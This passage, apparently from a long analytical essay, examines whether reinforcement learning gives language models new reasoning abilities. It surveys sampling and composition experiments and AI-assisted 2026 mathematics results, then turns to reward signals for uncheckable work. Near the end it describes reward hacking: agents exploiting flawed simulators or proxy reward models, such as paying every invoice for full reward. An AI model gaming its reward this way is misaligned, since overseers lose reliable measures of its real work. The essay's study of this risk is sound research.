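For the Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming, which the training had not covered. It also kept the base model's coverage at large k. The comparison with Phi is less informative, because GRPO barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. Lowering the temperature alone, which makes a model choose more probable tokens, gave Qwen2.5-Math two thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH500.

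*Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title, improves the method by starting the rewrites where the model is least certain of its next token. But when Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling on newer models with stronger training, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH500. On the harder AIME problems, it gave no consistent gain.

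The two teams' different baselines explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with answers drawn at a fairly low temperature, so their baseline was already somewhat sharpened. Measured from the low-temperature score in Karan and Du's results for Qwen2.5-Math, power sampling recovers 5.8 of the remaining 9.5 points, or 61%. The rest of the difference probably comes from harder problems and longer answers. On AIME, power sampling raised the share of answers that never reached a conclusion from 12.2% to 22.4%. Sharpening therefore accounts for much of what reinforcement learning does on problems a model often solves anyway, but little of what it does on AIME.

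### Borrowing a few words from the trained model

Zhang and colleagues then looked for where in an answer the AIME gain arises. They used Qwen3-4B, whose first-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.00% to 19.32% with GRPO. In their main experiment, the base and trained models each predicted the next token of the same unfinished answer. If their top choices differed, the program inserted the trained model's choice. Otherwise, the base model continued as usual.

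| What writes the answer | Correct on first attempt | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | – |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same, using its own favorite token wherever the two models differ | 14.74% | 51% |
| Base model with the trained model's tokens wherever the two differ | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

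The program borrowed only about 4% of the tokens. The effect of "Alright" is the clearest case of elicitation in these experiments, because the word contains no mathematics. The trained model usually opens with it, and it probably resembles the start of careful worked solutions in the pretraining data. Supplying that one word therefore achieved about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning here.

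The other borrowed tokens contributed more, and they are harder to imitate. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work. When Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule to make the base model write "Wait", accuracy fell to 4.48%. The trained model had apparently learned when to stop and check. Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

In a 6,200-token answer, 4% is about 250 tokens. An expert who could change 250 words of a student's proof could easily supply the main idea, so this result doesn't prove that training changes very little, though it is often read that way. The trained model also had to process every step to determine where to intervene. The experiment shows that the learned skill acts at few points, but not whether the base model already had it. Zhang and colleagues likewise say they have not shown the trained model finding solutions unavailable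 to the base model.

The experiment also weakens another of Yue and colleagues' arguments. They found that the trained model's answers were, on average per token, as predictable to the base model as its own more typical answers. But a few unlikely tokens can decide whether a solution succeeds while barely changing that average. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on five tokens, each of which the base model would choose one time in a hundred. The chance that it chooses all five is one in ten billion, yet they raise perplexity, the usual measure of average unpredictability, by only about 2%.

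At 256 attempts, Zhang and colleagues found the familiar pattern of the base model scoring slightly higher than the trained one, 61.64% to 61.40%. The mixture of the two reached 67.50%. Its lead over the base model may be due to chance, but its lead over the trained model is statistically significant. The trained model's choices can therefore help on problems that the trained model fails alone because it no longer varies its answers enough.

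Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, also found that the changes are sparse. They traced which attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, became active during training. Fine-tuning on written solutions activated many heads that stayed active, while GRPO activated a few and kept only those that helped earn reward. They conclude that GRPO mainly reuses existing pathways. Their tests of what the heads do gave less clear results. Halving the strength of one set of heads cut a model's AIME score from four problems out of 30 to one, but raised its score on another mathematics benchmark from 56% to 63%.

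### Learning to combine functions

Public benchmarks can't easily show whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities, because nobody outside the developer knows what a model saw in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by giving invented names to 25 functions that transform strings of letters. One function might delete repeated letters, turning "hello" into "helo", and another might write a string three times. In a problem that combines the two, the model has to work out that func_2(func_16("hello")) is "helohelohelo".

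Llama 3.1 8B first learned each function separately, from correct answers it had written while it could see the definitions. The team then hid the definitions and trained copies of the model in three ways. They tested all three on combinations of functions that this second stage had not used:

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
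| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to pairs | 15% | under 3% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on combinations of four from 1% to 15%, though the model had never trained on more than two. On combinations of five, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024 attempts. If training had only made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce, the lead would have shrunk with more attempts.

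The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target (for example, 95 + 18 − 14 = 99). Practice on strings alone raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, but only if the model had already learned the basic arithmetic form of the puzzle; otherwise it failed completely.

The skill may not be entirely new. Before the second stage, more than half of the model's failures on combinations of three functions came from ignoring the combination altogether. Llama's original training data must have included many nested functions in ordinary program code, so the first stage, with over 100,000 examples of single functions, may have trained it to treat every problem as a single function. Reinforcement learning would then have partly restored its earlier behavior. That can't easily explain the transfer to longer combinations,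 but it would mean that the model's performance just before the second stage understated what it could originally do.

Other experiments also found that models can learn to combine skills, but the results differ on what the models need first. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each part needs the previous result. If the model had seen two-part chains during fine-tuning, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. If it had seen only single parts, reinforcement learning on the longer chains brought no improvement. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found a similar pattern with combinations of four string functions. With reinforcement learning alone, the model stayed below 3%. After a warm-up on combined examples, it reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning raised that to about 50%, with half the training budget.

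This is largely because GRPO needs at least one success to learn from. Yuan and colleagues' model could sometimes solve pairs, so it had successes to reinforce, and what it learned from them helped with longer combinations. A model that starts with combinations of four has almost no successes to reinforce.

The kind of task also matters. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained separately on two mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but usually failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, though practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills. But in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters learned to write programs that simulate moving objects, and its success rate on unseen combinations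 rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. The paper's proposed explanation is that joining two pieces of a simulation is almost mechanical, whereas a mathematics problem may need a new plan.

Even models that learn to combine skills handle some combinations better than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) followed a model as it learned the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. It learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than it had practiced on, and to use arrangements of operations it had not seen. It learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on forms like a − (b / (c + d)), which nest towards the right.

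### When better steps become a new ability

Wang and colleagues argue that selection and new ability can be the same process seen at different scales. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently. It completes all five on 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of attempts. If training only makes the model more reliable at steps it could already do, raising its success rate on each to 70%, it completes all five on 0.7⁵, or 17%, of attempts.

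They tested this with four invented algebraic systems, which no pretraining text could have covered. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. A model's success rate on these problems closely followed the product of its success rates on the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made some skills worse, because the reward depends on the average over all problems.

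Wang and colleagues count a problem as beyond a model if the model's success rate on it is below 2.3%, the lowest upper bound that 128 failures can establish. By that standard, the rise from 0.24% to 17% is a new capability. Yue and colleagues' standard would not count it as one, because a model with a 0.24% success rate has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. The two teams could therefore agree on every measurement for problems of this length and still disagree about whether the model gained a new capability.

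The disagreement disappears on longer problems, where getting better at each step can make a practically unreachable problem solvable by anyone's standard. On a ten-step problem, the same starting model succeeds in six of every million attempts, so it has a 0.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. The improved model succeeds in 2.8% of attempts.

Single-step practice was enough here but not for Yuan and colleagues' string functions, probably because the models in the algebra experiment already knew to work through an expression one operation at a time and only needed to make fewer errors. Llama, after its first stage of training, mostly did not try to combine the string functions.

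### Problems with no initial success

The hardest case for RLVR is a problem that the base model never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, built a training method around such problems, and repeated it for three rounds:

1. The model attempts every problem 256 times, and the program sorts the problems by how many attempts the first success took.
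2. A stronger teacher model writes solutions to ten problems that the model barely solves and ten that it just fails to solve. The model trains on these.
3. GRPO training follows, on a range of difficulty chosen to include enough problems that the model sometimes solves.

Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. This is good evidence that a trained model can gain coverage on standard mathematics benchmarks. But the gain isn't due to reinforcement learning alone, because the teacher's solutions brought in outside methods, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a teacher's solutions extends coverage. The result mainly shows that very little outside help may be enough to get reinforcement learning started.

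Longer training is another proposed way past the limit. Cai and colleagues cite the 2025 study ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which found that longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues saw coverage fall as training went on, but they kept training on the same 2,000 problems. Extra steps on a fixed set give a model more chances to repeat itself, while extra steps on problems that get harder as it improves give it more successes to build on.

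### What decides the result

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in how hard the test problems are. On problems with one or two functions, the lead of Yuan and colleagues' trained model over its starting model shrinks with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but on problems with three or more it widens. A benchmark that the base model already covers can't show new ability. Qwen2.5-7B solves 96.2% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so training had almost nothing to add there. But this doesn't explain every negative result. The same model covered only 69.1% of the new competition problems in the longer experiment, and its coverage still fell despite the room for improvement.

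The other main condition is the mix of pretraining data. Reinforcement learning can combine skills only if the model already has them, and several experiments suggest that it also needs some earlier examples of skills being combined. An ability can therefore depend on both pretraining and reinforcement learning, which makes it harder to credit either one alone.

In terms of the four grades of novelty, the experiments reach selection and composition:

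| Study | Highest grade it supports | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Selection | Short training on a fixed set of problems |
| Karan and Du | Selection | Works much less well on hard problems |
| Zhang and colleagues | Selection, perhaps more | Borrowed tokens may carry new skill |
| Wang and colleagues | Composition | Some of the "new" problems were within reach of many attempts |
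| Yuan and colleagues | Composition | Artificial tasks, and a first stage that may have suppressed the skill |
| *RL Grokking Recipe* | Composition | Simulations that join easily |
| Cai and colleagues | More than selection | A teacher supplied some solutions |

*OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe* both tested models on problems that needed a qualitatively different method from the ones used in training. After reinforcement learning, the models still solved almost none of them.

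Premise 3 therefore holds in a limited form. Reinforcement learning can make a model reliably solve problems that its base model would almost never solve, if the model already has the skills those problems combine and can first succeed on easier ones. The sceptics are right that many ordinary training runs don't do this, and that the gains from those runs on familiar benchmarks are mostly in reliability. Greater reliability is still useful, because a model that succeeds once in 256 attempts helps only if something can identify the success, and outside mathematics and programming there is often no checker that can.

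All these results come from small, openly available models, most with 1 to 14 billion parameters and the largest with 32 billion. The training runs were also short. Yue and colleagues' longest run in the table above produced about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth of the number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero in early 2025. Larger models might gain more from reinforcement learning because they have more skills to combine, or less because they already solve more of the problems. Outsiders can't easily test this, because the comparison needs both the base model and its trained version, and the leading companies rarely release both.

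## What AI discoveries in mathematics and science show about novelty

Outsiders can at least study what the leading systems discover. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said language models "haven't, as far as I know, made a single new discovery". METR, a group that evaluates AI, recalls the remark as typical of its time in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). By the end of November 2026, AI had helped settle two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carried a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

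To count against the claim that AI merely recombines existing ideas, a discovery made with AI must have a main idea that was new and did not come from the people steering the work. The discovery supports the case for superhuman feedback only if a checker, used in training or during the search, made it possible.

### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

Two earlier systems from Google DeepMind show how a checker can drive discovery, and DeepMind has described both in detail.

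AlphaProof looks for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. It works much like AlphaZero, with proof steps in place of moves:

1. A language model translates about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in many versions, which yields some 80 million formal statements. A mistranslation does little harm, because the result is usually still something to prove or disprove.
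2. A network guides the search for each proof, estimating how much work remains instead of who will win.
3. Lean accepts or rejects each step. When a search succeeds, the network trains on the finished proof or disproof.
4. For a very hard problem, the system writes many variants of it and trains on those before returning to the original.

GRPO has difficulty with problems it never solves. The fourth step gets around this because some of the variants are easy enough to give a first success. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. It took days rather than the hours contestants were given, and people translated the problems into Lean for it.

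AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses feedback to search for better programs but not to train its models. A person supplies a program to improve and an evaluator that scores it. Language models propose changes to the code, the evaluator runs each new version, and the best versions go into a database from which the models draw their next starting points. The models' parameters never change, so everything the system learns is in the database. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969.

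The causes of the 2026 discoveries are much harder to identify. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied its October results, gives the computing used, ten summaries of the model's reasoning and statistics on the problems attempted, but does not describe how OpenAI trained the model. Anthropic has not disclosed how it trained the internal model behind the Riemann proof either. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems probably played a large part in both, but that is a guess based on how the companies trained earlier models.

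### How a fluid can blow up

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity of a fluid such as water changes. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning that it reaches infinite speeds in a finite time. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, explains a way to build such a flow, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa devised. Write the equation as

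N(u) = f

where u is the flow, N stands for the laws of motion and f is an outside force, such as stirring. Start with a flow u_lo that varies gently from place to place, under a force f_lo. Then add a fine ripple u_hi, at the cost of an extra force f_hi:

N(u_lo + u_hi) = f_lo + f_hi

The construction uses a ripple that the existing flow amplifies by itself, so the extra force can be tiny. Tao (2026) explains in a shorter post that the gentle part of the flow makes the ripple grow exponentially, while the ripple barely affects the gentle part. Just before blow-up, the ripple takes over and becomes the background for a still finer ripple. If each stage lasts half as long as the one before, infinitely many stages take only twice as long as the first.

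Keeping the force smooth is the hard part. If each stage's ripples are 100 times finer than the last stage's and need a force 1,000 times weaker, the slope of the force shrinks tenfold at each stage, because a ripple 100 times finer is 100 times steeper for its height. But the curvature of the force grows tenfold. For the total force to be smooth, its slope, curvature and all higher derivatives must stay finite, so the force added at each stage has to shrink faster than any fixed power of the ripples' width.

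Earlier work on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction, had not achieved a fully smooth force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, did so in the summer of 2026 with a variant of the method and heavy help from AI. Tao thought the variant would probably work for Navier–Stokes too.

On September 8, hours after Tao wrote this, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations themselves blow up under a smooth force. In June, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) had reported new results that seemed to count against AI's promise on this problem.

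In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge removed the outside force using a different method. They use a computer to find a flow that almost satisfies the equations and repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) calls this one of the approaches that experts expected to work. The Navier–Stokes proofs therefore look like composition, since people had already outlined the approaches, though nobody had managed to complete one.

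### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

How much credit OpenAI's agents deserve depends on what they started from. OpenAI's mathematicians directed about 10,000 agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes both sides' accounts of what came before.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had a breakthrough on August 15. OpenAI says it heard rumors on September 1 that two Millennium problems had been solved, and then set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents had the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first of them started. Buckmaster says OpenAI began only after hearing about his work. He had put all his drafts into Codex, and when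 he asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on them, he got no answer. OpenAI later denied having seen the work and said his prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model, Live Science reported in September.

Even by OpenAI's account, the agents had some help, because a rumor that a famous problem has been solved is a reason to keep trying. But the strategy of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa was already public, so the agents could have found their approach without Buckmaster's drafts. If they did see the drafts, they still completed a proof for Navier–Stokes that Buckmaster and his coauthors did not yet have. The grade of novelty is composition in either case, so the dispute mainly affects who deserves credit for the idea.

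### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Nobody had a proof to copy, so its solution in November doesn't raise the question of copying that the Navier–Stokes result does. The main uncertainty is how much of the work Alpöge and Claude each did.

By Alpöge's account, the proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Suppose a polynomial of degree D is zero at N different points, and that each of these zeros counts m times, as the zero of x² counts twice. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, so

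mN ≤ D, which gives N ≤ D/m

If D is 1,000 and m is 10, there are at most 100 such points. The larger m is, the fewer points there can be. But mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, and whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was unclear how to apply the method to the primes.

Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simplified problem, one of which was new. Claude then proposed replacing repeated zeros with a long chain of "theta lifts", an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift takes the place of one repetition. Studying the primes up to X requires about √X lifts, or about 1,000 for primes up to a million. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

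So a person chose the direction, and the model supplied at least one step that surprised an expert. Claude got much less guidance on an earlier result about the hypothesis, which was not a full proof. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that a staff member who is not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR also warns that generic prompts can hide human expertise, since people still choose the problems, train the models and check the solutions.

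Mathematicians know that the proof is correct but do not yet understand it well. It came as 175,187 Lean files, totaling about 17 million lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the release, a team at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, so most of the original's length was padding rather than brute force. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, a working draft, still depends on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright.

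Tao's first impression was that the proof draws on the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory. This makes it a composition of existing work at a depth few people could match. The chain of lifts might count as more than composition if it turns out to be a general way of giving whole numbers something like repeated zeros.

### Unique Games and linear programming

In 2002, Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which is roughly that for some problems with many simultaneous constraints, even a poor approximation is extremely hard to find. A known method can divide any network into two groups so that the number of links between them is at least 87.8% of the maximum possible. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, which means experts believe no efficient algorithm can do it.

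OpenAI released a proof on October 6, with a Lean version. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years, and her husband, Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information with so much redundancy that testing a few symbols can reveal errors. Such codes are standard in this field, but the proof replaced the usual ones with "some crazy recursive construction", built in layers out of copies of itself.

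This is the best candidate for invention among the 2026 results, though the kind of object was familiar. Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students had proved a weaker, related statement with a new code of their own, so experts were already looking for new codes. Minzer's team rushed out a 95-page draft in September when they heard about OpenAI's work, as Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) and 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) report. Moshkovitz thinks that a proof using a more natural code may also exist.

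People seem to have steered the October results very little. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of them came from one prompt to one agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service.

On November 24, OpenAI followed with a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Linear programming finds the best choice under constraints that are all simple sums, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. Efficient algorithms have existed since 1979, but they can need more arithmetic steps as the prices and quantities gain digits. The number of steps in a strongly polynomial algorithm depends only on the number of foods and nutrients. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts,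 2026) calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimization. The algorithm could combine known methods or depend on a new concept, so the importance of the problem does not determine the result's grade of novelty. By early December, experts had had less than two weeks to study it.

### The enzyme

Anthropic's best-known discovery outside mathematics has led to a dispute like the one over Navier–Stokes, but with less evidence to settle it. In September, the company said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

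He did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that Claude does not train on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them. If that is right, two groups found the same thing independently, which would make the agents comparable to a good research team but not ahead of one.

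The agents found something that already existed in nature, so the discovery is closer to selection than to invention. Its value is also unclear, because in early October nobody knew what the enzymes did, and only laboratory work can show that. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) found that few AI discoveries had yet been confirmed by experiment.

### Have discoveries sped up?

A few famous cases could be exceptions, so METR looked for changes in the overall rate of discovery, whoever or whatever made the discoveries. It found a sharp rise for security flaws in software. The last column of the table scales the 2026 count to a full year and divides it by the 2025 total:

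| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026, up to | Annual pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (June 24) | 8.3 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (August 5) | 10.9 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | 2.5 times |

AI discovered at least 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws, but only 1.3% of Microsoft's show any sign of AI involvement. More searching by people may explain some of the rise in discovered flaws. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly.

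METR found a likely but smaller acceleration in mathematics. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, though this measures output more than discovery. In 2026, AI had helped solve three problems from established lists of open problems. One was the Jacobian conjecture, from Stephen Smale's 1998 list of eighteen problems. Alpöge and Claude disproved it with a counterexample.

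METR saw no clear acceleration in optimization. The seven series it examined included the strength of the chess program Stockfish, the time needed to train small neural networks, and the exponent ω, where multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω steps. Improvements after 2010 had lowered ω by only 0.0024 in total, to 2.371339. AI agents collected and analyzed the data for the study, and METR says mistakes probably remain.

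Much of this was out of date by the autumn. OpenAI's October collection includes a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 2.25, which uses what Aaronson calls a completely different approach. It lowers the exponent by about fifty times as much as all previous work since 2010 combined. Three more of Smale's problems were also solved: the Riemann hypothesis, Navier–Stokes and strongly polynomial linear programming.

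### Does checkable search explain the results?

Sceptics can accept all these proofs and still say that a program which tries many things against a perfect checker will eventually succeed. That description fits AlphaEvolve quite well but fits the 2026 proofs less well, because an exact checker was often used only at the end.

OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof before a separate model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating it into Lean. Many of the October results had no Lean version when they came out. *虎嗅网* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the next day and patched 14 others because of sign errors. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats the company's warning that some of the unchecked results "could have issues". If Lean had controlled the search throughout, the finished proofs could not have contained such errors. So for much of the work, the models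 must have relied on their own judgment of which arguments were promising and which were sound.

METR's flat series also show that an exact measure of progress is not enough for rapid discovery. A chess engine's strength and a network's training time are easy to measure exactly, yet neither improved faster in 2026 than before. METR suggests several other factors, including spending on the search, how well the problem suits language models and whether companies keep their discoveries secret.

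The models could have learned their judgment from checkable problems during training, as AlphaZero did from finished games. METR mentions this shift, from training on human text to training against real outcomes, as one possible explanation for why discoveries appeared suddenly. If this explanation is right, the proofs are strong evidence for premises 2 and 3. But the models also had larger or better pretraining than their predecessors, and without details of the training, nobody outside the companies can tell how much each change contributed.

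### How new the ideas were

| Result | What people supplied | What AI seems to have added | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force | A published strategy | A complete proof | Composition |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | An expected route, and close collaboration | Much of the work along it | Composition |
| Riemann hypothesis | The direction and a simplified case | The chain of lifts and most of the technical argument | Deep composition, perhaps invention |
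| Unique Games Conjecture | The problem and a tradition of using codes | A new kind of code | Perhaps invention |
| Linear programming | The problem | An algorithm | Too early to judge |
| Enzyme system | Databases, and a disputed amount of guidance | A find in existing data | Selection |

The results rule out the claim that language models can only retrieve or select. They also make it hard to argue that models can combine only a few steps. Marcus's remaining position, that models compose but have not invented anything, fits most of the results in the table. The Unique Games code is the strongest evidence against that position. If researchers can use the code on unrelated problems, it will pass the same test for invention that applies to people's ideas.

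That test requires someone to extract the idea first. Tao regards solving a problem as a stand-in for the real goal of understanding. In early September, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. The Riemann and Unique Games proofs show how a new concept could go unnoticed in work that a computer has checked but people cannot yet follow. AI could also extract such ideas, and the shortened Riemann proof is a small step toward that.

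People posed every one of these problems, most of them decades ago. Deciding what to ask is part of mathematics but not of chess, which limits comparisons between the two. Buckmaster compared the Navier–Stokes result to the chess champion Garry Kasparov's defeat by the computer Deep Blue, and the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many have said of chess and Go.

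## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to general ability

Besides doing mathematics and programming, AGI must be able to write, advise, negotiate and manage as well as skilled people do. Premise 5 is that the gains from training on checkable tasks extend to this other work. This could happen because the skills themselves transfer, or because developers find good enough feedback for the other work and train on that too.

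### What mathematics, code and games have in common

Checking in these fields is cheap, exact and fast. A program can mark millions of answers in a training run, gives the same verdict every time and usually takes seconds. Much of the work that people are paid for lacks at least one of these advantages:

| Kind of work | Why the feedback is poor |
|---|---|
| Long projects | The result comes after months or years and reflects thousands of decisions at once |
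| Taste in writing, design or research | Competent judges disagree |
| Persuasion | A change of mind is measurable, but lies can cause it as well as good arguments |
| Management | Results also depend on staff, rivals and luck, and nobody can rerun the year |
| Physical work | Trials take real time, and failures break things |

Even an accurate result may provide very little information. Suppose a new method of managing projects raises their chance of success from 50% to 55%. To detect that difference reliably, a company would have to run about 1,600 projects with the new method and as many with the old one.

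Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that long tasks and vague tasks are hard for much the same reason. In a spring 2026 interview, which The Transcript Desk transcribed as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he points out that a mathematics problem can have a clear answer and still take a year. What to do on the first day is then open-ended, and the model has to judge partial progress, as it would in law or medicine.

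If he is right, working on long proofs helps prepare models for vaguer work. OpenAI's agents had to judge unfinished arguments for hours before Lean checked their Navier–Stokes proof, so models can learn some of this judgment. But a finished proof shows which of those arguments were sound, whereas people may never agree on why a product failed.

### Feedback for work that no program can check

Developers have several ways to produce a reward where there is no exact checker:

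| Method | What grounds the signal | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Learned judge | Past human preferences | Rewards whatever people or the judge overrate |
| Rubric | A list of criteria for each task | Omits some faults, and the grader may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet |
| Reference answer | An existing good answer | Penalizes good answers that differ from it |
| Simulated environment | A program that tracks what each action does | Contains bugs and leaves out consequences |
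| Delayed real outcome | Events in the world | Slow, noisy and subject to other causes |

A rubric breaks a vague question about quality into smaller ones that a judging model can answer with yes or no:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

A rubric for a medical question might give five points for advising emergency care, three for asking about current medication and two for using plain language. An answer that advises emergency care in plain language but doesn't ask about medication earns seven of the ten points, a score of 0.7.

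Reference answers make it possible to use RLVR in subjects such as economics and history. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a small model to compare each answer with the reference. The reward is 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 if the small model can't find a final answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes another method, which rewards a model according to the probability it assigns to the reference answer. Neither method can identify an answer that is better than the reference.

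A simulated environment might be a mock office computer, where a program checks whether the agent has paid an invoice. If the simulator never includes a fraudulent invoice, the agent can earn full reward by paying every invoice it receives. Yang and colleagues list such errors in the environment among the main risks of training with less human supervision.

Real outcomes do not have this problem, but they arrive too slowly to grade every attempt. One remedy is to train a judge model to predict them, as AlphaZero's network learned to predict who would win. But AlphaZero learned from millions of finished games, and few professions produce results nearly that fast.

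### Why a higher score can mean worse work

The main objection to all these methods is reward hacking, which gets worse the harder a learner optimizes an imperfect signal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model's scores as the true reward. The large model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then trained a language model to score highly on a proxy.

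The true reward rose and then fell, following the curve

true reward = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far training has moved the model. α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain. The true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 3 and β = 1, for example, it is 3.0 at d = 1 and 5.7 at d = 3. It peaks at 7.4, where d is also 7.4, and is almost back to zero at d = 20, while the proxy's score rises throughout.

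Random error explains part of the difference. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus random error, and the error has the same spread as the quality. An answer that scores two points above the mean is then, on average, only one point above the mean in quality. The learner gets half the improvement the score indicates, but answers with higher scores still tend to be better.

Quality falls only if the proxy's errors get worse on the unusual answers that training produces. For example, if longer answers in the proxy's training data were better because they covered more, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after the model has nothing useful to add. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point had the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the best quality the model reached.

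More human data moves the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

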